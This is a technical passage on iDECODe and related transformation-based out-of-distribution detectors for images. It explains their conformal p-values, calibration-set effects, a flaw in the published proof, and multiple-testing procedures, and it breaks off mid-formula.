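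The squared difference has the same weakness, since in this example it is 0.0018 for the cat and 0.0010 for the unfamiliar image. Near-uniform predictions alone therefore don't explain why KL divergence should do worse. Such predictions are also not typical on unfamiliar data, since the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers.

The second form of the score doesn't have this problem. A network that spreads its probability evenly over four rotations gets a cross-entropy of 1.39, compared with 0.02 for one that assigns 98% probability to the correct rotation. However, the network may also predict the rotations of unfamiliar images correctly, which can give those images low scores too.

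### Earlier detectors that guess the transformation

The second form is older than iDECODe. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) treated images of one class, such as dogs, as normal and everything else as anomalous. They combined an optional flip, nine translations and four rotations into 72 transformations, and trained a classifier to identify which one had been applied to an image. To score a new image, the detector applies all 72 transformations and runs the classifier on each result. The simple version averages the probabilities assigned to the correct transformations. The full version fits a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over vectors of probabilities that sum to one, to the classifier's outputs on normal images, and measures how well the new outputs fit it.

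The full version had a mean AUROC of 86.0% on CIFAR-10 when each class was treated as normal in turn, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method. Golan and El-Yaniv wrote that the simple version was only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger gap. The simple version had 81.6% on CIFAR-10, and on a dataset of clothing pictures it had 79.8%, compared with 93.5% for the full version.

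In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) split the task into separate predictions of rotation, vertical translation and horizontal translation. This raised the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 83.3% with rotation alone to 90.1%. They also added a rotation task to an ordinary ten-class classifier and combined the rotation error with a measure of how far the class prediction is from uniform. The combined score had a mean AUROC of 96.2% across eight kinds of OOD data, compared with 91.4% for softmax confidence. They explain that a network may recognize a zebra by its texture but needs the shape to tell whether the zebra is upside down.

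GOAD, the detector that Bergman and Hoshen proposed, addresses a flaw in these methods. The classifier trains only on normal images, so nothing determines its output on anomalies. Ideally it would answer that a rotated anomaly fits none of the transformations, but softmax forces the probabilities to add up to one, and the resulting scores are erratic. GOAD instead learns a feature space in which each transformation $m$ of the normal data clusters around a center $c_m$, and computes the probability of a transformation from the distances to these centers. If $d_m$ is the squared distance from the features of a transformed input to $c_m$, and there are $K$ transformations, the probability of transformation $m$ is

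$$\frac{\delta + e^{-d_m}}{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d_j}}.$$

Far from all the centers, the exponentials vanish and the small constant $\delta$ makes every transformation equally likely, so the score is high.

GOAD also extends the method to tabular data by replacing rotations with random affine maps, which turn an input $x$ into $W_m x + b_m$. These maps did badly on images because they scramble the pixel order that convolutional networks rely on.

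Later results make it less clear how much the distances help. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) found that an ordinary classifier performed about as well when it replaced GOAD. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these detectors on the same ResNet-18 network. GOAD's mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for plain rotation prediction. Adding translations to rotations raised AUROC by only 1.4 points on this network, compared with almost 7 in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues.

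CSI adds contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to different versions of one image and dissimilar features to different images. CSI treats rotated copies of an image as different images, whereas other contrastive methods normally treat them as versions of the same image or leave them out. It does this so that the network learns to separate normal images from slightly abnormal ones. It also trains the network to predict the rotation. Its score combines the similarity to the nearest training image, the length of the feature vector and the output of the rotation classifier. CSI's mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.3%.

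CSI's shifted images are transformed copies of normal images, and iDECODe's network also trains on such copies. This weakens Kaur and colleagues' objection that CSI uses shifted images as OOD data during training while iDECODe needs no OOD data.

Golan and El-Yaniv explicitly do not address how to choose the threshold, and Kaur and colleagues say that none of these detectors has a guarantee. iDECODe adds the conformal ranking and draws its transformations at random.

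### Work from 2026

Two detectors from 2026 also use the response to transformations. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, apply the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At each step the model computes a score field $s$, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable. (This is unrelated to the non-conformity score.) If someone rotates the image, the field should rotate with it, so $g'$ is here a real rotation of the output. The detector rotates the image, computes the field, rotates the field back and compares it with the original:

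$$g^{-1} s(g(x)) \quad\text{against}\quad s(x).$$

This score requires no extra training and can detect an anomaly even if the size of the field looks normal. The comparison is made pixel by pixel, so it also gives a map of where equivariance fails. Rouzoumka and colleagues report that the score separated targets well from the background in radar images.

*Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) reimplements the method as a baseline and puts its raw values on a common scale using only in-distribution data, typically with a density estimate or a z-score. Neither bounds the false-detection rate as conformal ranking does, but a developer could get that bound by ranking the final score against a calibration set.

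*TriScore* (2026) uses the first form as one of three signals. It compares a classifier's predictions on an image, its mirror image and a central crop at 90% of the original size. Checking only whether the top label or the entropy changes is simpler, but it can miss a change in the prediction. For example, if a prediction goes from 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% horse to 70% cat, 10% dog and 20% horse, the top label and the entropy stay the same, but the squared difference is 0.02.

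### Projective transformations or rotations

Kaur and colleagues tested both of their image sets with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and five random transformations per image. The AUROC was as follows:

| OOD data | Projective transformations | Four rotation ranges |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.70% | 92.37% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 85.98% | 87.52% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 87.97% | 89.43% |
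| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 78.04% | 83.08% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 99.98% | 88.15% |

Projective transformations do better on SVHN and Places365, and rotations do better on the other three datasets. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be out-of-distribution in different ways, and leave the question to future work. The transformations may not be the only cause, because the projective score is a squared error and the rotation score is a cross-entropy.

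The 99.98% on Places365 is hard to explain by image content, since LSUN also consists of scenes and reaches only 85.98%. Differences in how the images were cropped or resized could partly explain the gap.

A developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't use such a table to choose transformations, but normal data alone can give some guidance. Golan and El-Yaniv found that blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve made detection worse, and they suspect that these transformations erase important features. Tack and colleagues train a plain contrastive network on normal images and measure how well its score separates them from their transformed copies. The transformations with the highest AUROC in this test also worked best in their detector. This criterion was designed for CSI, and it is not known whether it carries over to iDECODe.

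### When the score carries no signal

A network that is exactly invariant by construction is also useless in the second form. Its features are the same before and after the transformation, so its error is at chance level for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Symmetrical objects cause a similar problem even when the network has no built-in invariance. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this with handwritten digits, using only two transformations in each test:

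| Normal digit | Anomalous digit | Transformations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | none or mirror image | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | none or mirror image | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | none or shift by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

In the second form, symmetry in the normal data makes anomalies harder to detect, but symmetry in the anomalies themselves helps. For example, an 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so a network trained on 8s learns little from flips. If the normal digit is 3, the network learns to recognize flips, and an 8 stands out because its flip is hard to recognize.

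The first form can miss symmetrical anomalies. If rotating an image leaves it unchanged, then $g(x) = x$ and the error is exactly zero, however strange the object is.

Symmetrical objects can lower the detection rate even when they make up a small part of the normal data. Suppose 10% of the normal images from a factory camera show round washers from above, and the rest show brackets. The network can't predict how far a washer has been rotated, so the washers get the highest calibration scores. At ε = 0.05, the detector then flags only images that score higher than about half of the washers. An unfamiliar part whose rotation the network can't predict will often score no higher than that, so the detector will miss it. The false-detection rate remains within its bound.

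The score also fails when the network can predict the orientation of an OOD image as easily as that of a normal one. A network trained on cars may learn that wheels belong at the bottom and sky at the top, which is also true of trucks. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding the rotation task to their CIFAR-10 classifier raised the AUROC from 91.9% to 98.9% on house numbers, but only from 87.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training data.

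Varied normal data may make this worse, because the network then has to learn cues that work for many kinds of objects. When Golan and El-Yaniv used broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes as the normal data, the AUROC was 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects, compared with 95.7% for cars in CIFAR-10. They attributed such results to the diversity within the groups, though animals such as crabs and spiders also have no fixed upright position in photographs.

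An unfamiliar truck may be easy to orient but hard to classify, so one remedy is to add a second signal. Hendrycks and colleagues add the class prediction, and *TriScore* adds two other scores. The conformal bound also applies to a combined score, as long as the developer fixes the combination before looking at the calibration set.

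## Combining several random transformations into one score

The equivariance error of an image depends on the transformation as well as on the image. Suppose a network has been trained to predict which of four rotations was applied to an image, and for a certain house number it assigns 70% to "upright" and 10% to each of the other answers, however the image is turned. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 when the image is upright and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for the other three rotations. A detector that draws a single rotation at random will leave the image upright a quarter of the time, and the house number's error will then be as low as an ordinary photograph's. With five independent draws, all five leave it upright only once in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times.

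The same noise affects in-distribution images. An unusually hard transformation can give a photograph of a cat a high error, and if that photograph is in the calibration set, its score raises the threshold that an OOD input must exceed to be detected.

Kaur and colleagues therefore draw $n$ transformations $g_1, \dots, g_n$ for each input and add up the errors:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L[M(g_i(x)),\; g_i'M(x)].$$

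The sum is one choice for $F$, the function that combines the $n$ errors into one number. The average would give the same p-values, since dividing every score by $n$ doesn't change the ranking. Because the detector combines the errors before ranking, it gets one p-value per input. Ranking each error separately would give $n$ dependent p-values, which the detector would then have to combine.

### Algorithm 1

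Before the detector can run, the developer draws $n$ transformations for each of the $k$ calibration inputs, with new draws for every input, and stores the resulting scores. The draws come from a distribution $Q_G$ over the set of transformations, which is uniform in the experiments. Algorithm 1 of the iDECODe paper then handles a new input $x$ in four lines:

1. $(g_1, \dots, g_n) \sim Q_G^n$. The detector draws $n$ transformations for $x$, independently of each other and of all the calibration draws. The same transformation can come up twice.
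2. $\mathcal{V}(x) = \{L[M(g_i(x)),\, g_i'M(x)] : 1 \le i \le n\}$. It applies each transformation to $x$, runs the network, and lists the $n$ errors.
3. $P = \dfrac{\#\{j : F(\mathcal{V}(x_j)) \ge F(\mathcal{V}(x))\} + 1}{k+1}$. It combines the errors into one score and ranks this against the stored calibration scores.
4. Return 1 if $P < \varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, where 1 means that the detector flags $x$ as OOD.

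As an example, take four rotations, $n = 5$ and ε = 0.10, with these 19 invented calibration scores:

0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.68, 0.84, 1.05, 1.32, 1.70, 2.24, 3.10, 4.65, 5.90

If the network assigns 95% probability to the correct rotation each time, the input scores 5 × (−ln 0.95) = 0.26. Fourteen calibration scores are at least that high, so the p-value is 15/20 = 0.75 and the input passes. If the network assigns 25% to every rotation each time, the input scores 5 ln 4 = 6.93. No calibration score is that high, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05 and the detector flags the input.

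The second result depends on the hardest calibration images. If the hardest one, perhaps a frog photographed from above, had scored 7.80 instead of 5.90, the p-value would be 2/20 = 0.10. That is not below ε, so the input would pass.

### Why random draws leave the bound intact

The rank argument for the bound assumed a fixed function $s$ that turns each input into a number. Here the same image can get a different score each time, so $S$ is not a fixed function of the image. It is a fixed function of the image and its transformations together, so the solution is to treat

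$$(x, g_1, \dots, g_n)$$

as one enlarged data point. If the images are independent draws from one distribution $D$, and each image gets its own independent transformations from $Q_G$, the enlarged points are independent draws from the product distribution $D \times Q_G^n$. The detector applies the same function to every enlarged point, so the scores are also independent and identically distributed. The rank argument then applies as before. If the images are only exchangeable, the enlarged points are exchangeable too, which is enough.

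Theorem 1 of the iDECODe paper states that if no scores tie, the p-value of an in-distribution input is uniform over its $k+1$ possible values. Corollary 1 bounds the false-detection rate. The theorem is stated "for any" $F$, but the no-ties condition rules out some choices. For example, if $F$ is constant, all the scores tie, so the p-value is not uniform, though the bound still holds.

$F$ doesn't have to treat the $n$ errors alike. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the training of language models, uses the position of the first correct answer among several random attempts as a score. This score depends on the order of the attempts, but the proof only requires the examples to be exchangeable, not the attempts within each example.

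The number of draws doesn't matter for the bound either. iDECODe ranks the sum it computed, so the bound holds even if $S(x)/n$ is a poor estimate of the average error over all transformations. There is no sampling error to correct for, even with $n = 1$. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that an earlier method for protecting conformal prediction against adversarial noise did need such a correction. Its guarantee was about an exact average over random noise, but in practice the method used a finite sample and ignored the sampling error. They fixed this by using the sample average itself as the score, and proved that such scores are independent and identically distributed if every input gets its own noise.

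### A mistake in the published proof

Appendix A of the iDECODe paper proves Theorem 1 slightly differently. It says that the scores are independent and identically distributed conditional on the proper training set and all the transformations. Including the transformations is wrong because, once the draws are known, different inputs have different transformations, and their scores can have different distributions.

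Suppose there are only two transformations, a mild one and a severe one, and the severe one always gives a higher error, whatever the image. Let there be one calibration image ($n = 1$). The p-value is 1/2 if the new image has the higher score and 1 otherwise, and by the theorem these are equally likely. But if the new image gets the severe transformation and the calibration image the mild one, the p-value is always 1/2, and if the transformations are swapped, it is always 1. The two values are equally likely only when both images get the same transformation. When the transformations differ, the scores are still independent given the draws, but they aren't identically distributed.

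The theorem survives because it averages over the draws. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so the probability of a p-value of 1/2 is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12,$$

as the theorem says. The proof is easy to repair, since the same paragraph of the appendix also points out that the enlarged data points are independent and identically distributed. It is enough to condition on the proper training set, which fixes the network, and leave the transformations random.

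The mistake matters for reading the guarantee, which covers the whole procedure, including the random draw of a transformation, but doesn't hold for each transformation separately. With a large calibration set, about half of the calibration images get the severe transformation, and the highest 5% of the scores all come from that half. At ε = 0.05, an ordinary new image then has a 10% chance of being flagged if it gets the severe transformation and no chance if it gets the mild one, which averages to 5%.

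*Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (Sornwanee, 2026) argues that four papers on conformal prediction make a similar mistake by stating an insufficient condition for randomized scores. They require each score to have the right distribution on its own, but validity depends on the joint distribution of all the scores.

### Every input needs the same rule

The proof requires the calibration inputs and the new input to get their transformations in the same way. The proof fails if the developer draws one transformation at random for the whole calibration set and then draws a new one for each new input. In the example with two transformations and ε = 0.05, the calibration set has a 50% chance of getting the mild transformation. If it does, every new image that gets the severe transformation is flagged, and the false-detection rate is about 52.5%. If the calibration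 set gets the severe transformation, the rate is about 2.5%. The average is 27.5%, far above ε.

Sornwanee gives a simpler counterexample, in which two calibration scores equal one random number and the new score equals another. The new score is then the highest of the three half of the time, instead of a third.

Calibration images can share transformations as long as new images use the same ones. A developer can draw five transformations once and apply them to every calibration image and every new image. The score is then a fixed function of the image, so the original rank argument applies directly. The detector also returns the same result every time it runs on a given image, which isn't guaranteed with Algorithm 1 or smoothed p-values. The drawback is that if the five transformations happen to work poorly, the detector keeps using them.

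Other violations are easier to commit by accident:

- If the calibration scores are sums of 5 errors and the new scores are sums of 20, the new scores are about four times too large, and the detector flags far too many ordinary inputs.
- If an operator runs the detector three times on each new input and flags it when any run does, the false-detection rate can be as high as 3ε.
- If the developer learns a weight for each transformation from the calibration set, this breaks the rule against tuning the score on that set. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, average a classifier's predictions over transformed copies of an image, and set aside 20% of their held-out data to learn the weights.

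The detector can use a more complex rule, as long as it applies the same rule to calibration and test images. For example, it could stop after one transformation when the error is very low and draw four more otherwise.

Even with identical rules, the images may arrive already transformed. If someone mounts a camera sideways, a network that guesses rotations will be wrong about ordinary scenes. Van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025), in *CP²*, point out that such a shift can violate exchangeability. It can also hurt the underlying network. In their test, rotating images by multiples of 90 degrees lowered the average precision of a standard image-segmentation network from 47.81 to 12.79.

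### How much the extra transformations help

Kaur and colleagues varied $n$ with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and got these AUROCs:

| OOD data | Projective, $n=1$ | Projective, $n=5$ | Projective, $n=20$ | Rotations, $n=1$ | Rotations, $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.60% | 78.04% | 79.92% | 82.46% | 83.08% |
| SVHN | 92.86% | 95.70% | 96.50% | 92.09% | 92.37% |
| LSUN | 79.47% | 85.98% | 87.94% | 86.65% | 87.52% |
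| ImageNet | 82.21% | 87.97% | 89.58% | 88.59% | 89.43% |
| Places365 | 96.87% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 86.73% | 88.15% |

On CIFAR-100 with projective transformations, the first four extra draws add 5.4 points and the next fifteen add only 1.9. At a 10% false-detection rate, the detection rate rises from 43.76% with one draw to 48.70% with five and 51.15% with 20, so the detector still misses almost half of these images.

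A simple model explains why the gains flatten. Suppose the average error of an input over $n$ draws has a normal distribution, with a mean that is higher by 1 for OOD inputs. Its variance has two parts. One part, 0.5, comes from differences between inputs, since some images are harder than others under every transformation. The other part, $0.5/n$, comes from the luck of the draw and shrinks as $n$ grows. The difference between the scores of a random OOD input and a random in-distribution one then has mean 1 and variance $2(0.5 + 0.5/n) = 1 + 1/n$, so

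$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 76% for $n = 1$, 82% for $n = 5$ and 84% for $n = 20$. Even infinitely many draws would give only 84.1%, because they don't change the differences between inputs. A truck that the network can always orient will keep its low score however many rotations the detector tries.

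The numbers in this model are invented, but its shape fits the data well. Fitting the two variances to the CIFAR-100 results for $n = 1$ and $n = 5$ gives almost equal values, and the model then predicts 79.6% for $n = 20$ (measured: 79.92%). The predicted ceiling is about 80%. The same calculation comes within 0.4 points of the measured value at $n = 20$ for all five OOD datasets.

Rotations gain much less from extra draws, only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. In the model, this means that the random choice of transformation accounts for a much smaller part of the variance. One plausible reason is that projective transformations vary in scale and in the positions of all four corners, so some are much harder to estimate than others. A single rotation also does better on CIFAR-100 than 20 projective transformations. A developer with a poor AUROC may therefore gain more from changing the transformations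 than from adding draws. The audio experiments are consistent with this, since the mean AUROC was 56.61% with 1 mask, 59.31% with 5 and still only 60.09% with 20.

Averaging the errors instead of adding them doesn't make it safe to use different values of $n$ for calibration and for new inputs. Suppose a developer calibrates with 20 draws per image, then uses one draw for each new input to save time. The new scores have the same mean as the calibration scores but vary more, so under the model the false-detection rate at ε = 0.05 is about 12%.

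### Running cost

Computation grows linearly with $n$. With the image network of Kaur and colleagues, the detector can encode the original image once and reuse the result, so a new input takes $n + 1$ forward passes through the encoder, plus $n$ runs of the small decoder. The encoder runs 2 times for $n = 1$, 6 for $n = 5$ and 21 for $n = 20$, compared with one forward pass for softmax confidence. Comparing a classifier's predictions before and after each transformation also takes $n + 1$ passes, but the system already runs the first one to classify the image. A network that predicts the transformation from the transformed copy alone takes $n$ passes.

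Calibration is done only once. For 5,000 images, it takes 30,000 passes with $n = 5$ and 105,000 with $n = 20$. For new inputs, a graphics processor can handle the transformed copies as one batch, so the delay may grow more slowly than the computation. On CIFAR-100, using 20 projective transformations instead of 5 takes 3.5 times as many passes and detects about 2.5 more of every 100 OOD images, at a 10% false-detection rate.

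## Choosing the threshold and the size of the calibration set

The bound on the false-detection rate holds on average over possible calibration sets, but most users have only one. Suppose a hospital calibrates a detector on 1,000 scans with ε = 0.05. If unusually few of those scans have high scores, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will flag more than 5% of ordinary scans until someone recalibrates it.

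### How far one calibration set can be off

The detector flags an input when its score exceeds the ℓ-th largest calibration score, where $\ell = \lfloor (k+1)\varepsilon \rfloor$. (The strict rule $p < \varepsilon$ lowers ℓ by one if $(k+1)\varepsilon$ is a whole number, which doesn't happen at the sizes below.) For a given calibration set, the false-detection rate is the share of all in-distribution inputs that score above this threshold.

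To find how this share varies, take each calibration score and ask what share of in-distribution inputs would score higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution and the calibration inputs are independent draws, these $k$ shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The false-detection rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them, and the ℓ-th smallest of $k$ uniform numbers has a Beta distribution:

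$$\text{false-detection rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; k+1-\ell).$$

Its mean is $\ell/(k+1)$, which is the marginal rate, and its variance is $\ell(k+1-\ell)/[(k+1)^2(k+2)]$. At ε = 0.05 this gives:

| Calibration inputs $k$ | ℓ | Mean rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of a rate above 5% | Chance of a rate above 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
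| 100 | 5 | 4.95% | 2.1 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.00% | 0.7 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.00% | 0.2 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% | under 0.01% |

Almost half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%, however large they are. More data only reduces the size of the excess.

A smaller ε needs more calibration data. The standard deviation of the actual false-detection rate, as a fraction of ε, is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/(k\varepsilon)}$, so keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of ε takes about 1,900 calibration inputs at ε = 0.05, 9,900 at ε = 0.01 and 99,900 at ε = 0.001. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 inputs, a detector set to 1% can have an actual rate above 1.5%. By the Beta law, this happens for about 3% of calibration sets of that size.

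Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound of $e^{-2k\Delta^2}$ on the chance that the false-detection rate exceeds ε by more than Δ. This bound is very loose when ε is small. With 1,000 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, the bound on the chance of a rate above 7% is 45%, while the Beta law gives a chance of about 0.4%.

The Beta law requires independent draws, whereas the marginal bound requires only exchangeability. Suppose an archive holds 1,001 scans and a hospital randomly picks 1,000 of them for calibration. Only one scan is left to test, so the false-detection rate given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the detector flags that scan. The rate still averages to at most 5% over the possible picks.

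### What this means for iDECODe's experiments

Kaur and colleagues tested their bound at ten values of ε, from 0.05 to 0.5. They drew 1,000 calibration images with replacement from 5,000 held-out images, repeated this five times, and showed the false-detection rates as box plots. They describe the rate as bounded by ε "on average", which is all the theorem guarantees. At ε = 0.05, the rates from five independent calibration sets of this size would all be at or below 5% only about 4% of the time, so a few rates above ε in such a plot are not evidence against the theorem.

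The five sets were not fully independent because they came from the same 5,000 images. If those images have unusually low scores, all five thresholds will be too low, and the spread of the box plot won't show it. At ε = 0.05, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

The calibration sets in the audio experiments were much smaller. Kaur and colleagues held out 75 recordings, 15 from each of five classes, so no p-value can be below 1/76 (1.3%), and a detector with ε = 0.01 would never flag anything. At ε = 0.05 the detector flags recordings that score above the third-largest calibration score. Across calibration sets, its false-detection rate follows a Beta(3, 73) distribution with a mean of 3.9%, but about one set in twenty gives a rate above 8%, and the AUROC figures for audio don't reflect this variation.

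### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

A user who wants a guarantee that holds more than just on average can ask for a false-detection rate of at most ε with a confidence of $1-\delta$, say 90%. The remaining 10% is the risk of drawing a calibration set that leads to a rate above ε.

If the user has fixed ε in advance, the Beta law determines how far to lower ℓ so that the chance of a false-detection rate above ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, ℓ must drop from 50 to 41 with 1,000 calibration inputs, which lowers the average false-detection rate to 4.1%. The average is 4.7% with 10,000 inputs and only 2.0% with 100. With fewer than 45 inputs, even setting the threshold at the largest calibration score gives a rate above 5% for more than 10% of calibration sets.

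This correction works for only one value of ε. A user who may change ε later, or who wants to pass the p-values on to another statistical procedure, needs a bound that holds at every threshold at once. For this purpose Bates and colleagues define calibration-conditional p-values, which satisfy

$$P\big(\,P(p^{\text{cond}} \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \;\text{ for all } t\,\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

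for in-distribution inputs. The inner probability is the false-detection rate for one calibration set, and the outer one covers the luck of drawing that set.

Flagging every input with an ordinary p-value of at most $i/(k+1)$ gives a false-detection rate equal to the $i$-th smallest of $k$ uniform numbers, $U_{(i)}$. The method therefore uses increasing numbers $b_1, \dots, b_k$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $U_{(i)}$ is at most $b_i$, and replaces the p-value $i/(k+1)$ with $b_i$. These numbers don't depend on the data, so a developer can compute them once and store them in a table.

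Many sequences $b_i$ would work, and the choice matters because only small p-values lead to flags. The standard DKWM inequality adds the same amount to every p-value. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, this amount is 0.039, which raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.040. (Bates and colleagues report a value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040.) They instead use a generalized Simes inequality, which is tight for small p-values but loose for large ones. It raises a p-value of 0.001 to only 0.0046, and one of 0.025 to 0.0377. They also describe a version tuned by simulation that is less conservative for larger p-values and takes a few seconds to compute for 10,000 calibration inputs.

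The Simes adjustment lowers the detection rate. With 1,000 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, the adjusted detector flags only inputs whose ordinary p-value is at most 33/1001. It misses OOD inputs with ordinary p-values between 3.3% and 5%, which the unadjusted detector would catch. The simpler correction for a single ε raises the limit to 41/1001, so it is the better choice if ε will not change. The Simes-adjusted p-values also give an upper bound on the false-detection rate at every raw score threshold, which is useful for correcting benchmark figures.

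### When most flags are false

Most flags can be false when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with a 90% detection rate at ε = 0.05 raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its flags are false.

A better score doesn't do much to reduce the share of false flags at this threshold. At a 10% false-detection rate, iDECODe with five projective transformations detects 93.81% of house numbers but only 48.70% of CIFAR-100 images. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were house numbers, the detector would correctly flag about 94 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be false. If they were CIFAR-100 images instead, it would correctly flag about 49, and 95% of its flags would be false.

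Lowering ε is more effective. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, half of the flags would be correct at a false-detection rate of 0.9%, and nine in ten would be correct at 0.1%. In practice the detection rate falls along with ε. Avoiding false alarms altogether is harder still. For a 95% chance of no false alarms in 10,000 inputs, the usual Bonferroni rule divides 5% by the number of inputs, giving ε = 0.000005, and the detector then needs at least 200,000 calibration inputs to flag anything. Angelopoulos and colleagues show, for the equivalent problem with prediction sets, that conformal methods can't do much better than this rule when the calibration set is large.

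### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

If the inputs arrive in a batch, the user can bound the false discovery rate instead, which counts the share of false flags as zero if there are no flags. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure of 1995 takes a target $q$ and the p-values of all $m$ inputs, and works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $j$ for which $p_{(j)} \le qj/m$.
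3. Flag the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no $j$ qualifies.

For example, with ten inputs and $q$ = 0.1, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.033, 0.038, 0.24 and five larger ones, the fourth p-value is the last to meet its limit. The procedure therefore flags the first four inputs, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.033 is above its limit of 0.03.

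The limits come from an estimate of how many flags are false. At most about $mt$ in-distribution inputs are expected to have p-values below a threshold $t$. If $R$ inputs have p-values below $t$, the estimated share of false flags is $mt/R$, and the procedure picks the largest threshold that keeps this share at or below $q$. The threshold is therefore more lenient for a batch with many unusual inputs.

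Suppose 90 of the 100 OOD inputs in the batch of 10,000 have p-values of at most 0.001. With $q$ = 0.1, the procedure sets the threshold near 0.001 and flags about 100 inputs, of which about 10 are false alarms. Detecting 90% of OOD inputs at this threshold requires a much better score than detecting 90% at ε = 0.05. If the score isn't good enough, the procedure flags fewer inputs or none.

With $k$ calibration points, no p-value can be below $1/(k+1)$, so the procedure must flag either at least $m/[q(k+1)]$ of the $m$ inputs or none. For 10,000 inputs and $q = 0.1$, this minimum is 100 inputs with 1,000 calibration points and 20 with 5,000. With the 75 calibration points used in the audio experiments, it would be 1,316.

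### Why a shared calibration set doesn't break it

The original guarantee for the procedure assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values for a batch are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every input in the batch tends to get a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds, because the p-values have a strong form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Under PRDS, a higher p-value for an in-distribution input never makes large p-values across the batch less likely.

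Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They add one in-distribution input, A, to the calibration set. For every other input $i$, $C_i$ is the number of scores in this enlarged set that are at least as high as its own. A is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so its rank among them is uniform whatever the values of the $C_i$, and its p-value $p_A$ is independent of the $C_i$.

The actual p-value of input $i$ doesn't count A, so it is $(1 + C_i)/(k+1)$ if A scores lower than $i$, and $C_i/(k+1)$ if A scores at least as high. With the $C_i$ fixed, increasing $p_A$ moves A down the ranking. Some inputs that were below A are now above it, and their p-values rise by $1/(k+1)$. No p-value falls, which is what PRDS requires.

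A theorem of Benjamini and Yekutieli then bounds the false discovery rate by $q$ times the in-distribution share of the batch. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that no two scores are equal. iDECODe's random transformations preserve independence as long as they are drawn independently for each input.

If many inputs are OOD, this bound is well below $q$ and the procedure is stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates the in-distribution share from the number of large p-values and raises the target to compensate. This roughly doubles the target if half the batch is OOD and changes almost nothing if 1% is. Bates and colleagues proved that the correction is valid for conformal p-values, which positive dependence alone isn't enough to establish.

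All these bounds still average over calibration sets. Calibration-conditional p-values avoid this. They are independent of each other once the calibration set is fixed, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the false discovery rate for that set is at most $q$.

### Why Fisher's test fails

Fisher's test answers a different question about a batch: whether it contains any OOD inputs at all. It adds up the logarithms of the $m$ p-values and raises an alarm if

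$$-2\sum_{i=1}^m \log p_i$$

exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. For independent p-values, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. (Detectors for video also use Fisher's test to combine p-values from several transformations.)

With a shared calibration set, the correlation between the terms of any two in-distribution inputs is $1/(k+2)$. This is only 0.1% for 1,000 calibration inputs, but a batch of 3,000 has about 4.5 million pairs, and together they make the variance of the sum about four times as large as the test assumes. In general, if the batch is γ times the size of the calibration set, the variance grows by a factor of $1+\gamma$. Bates and colleagues showed that the chance of a false alarm then approaches

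$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

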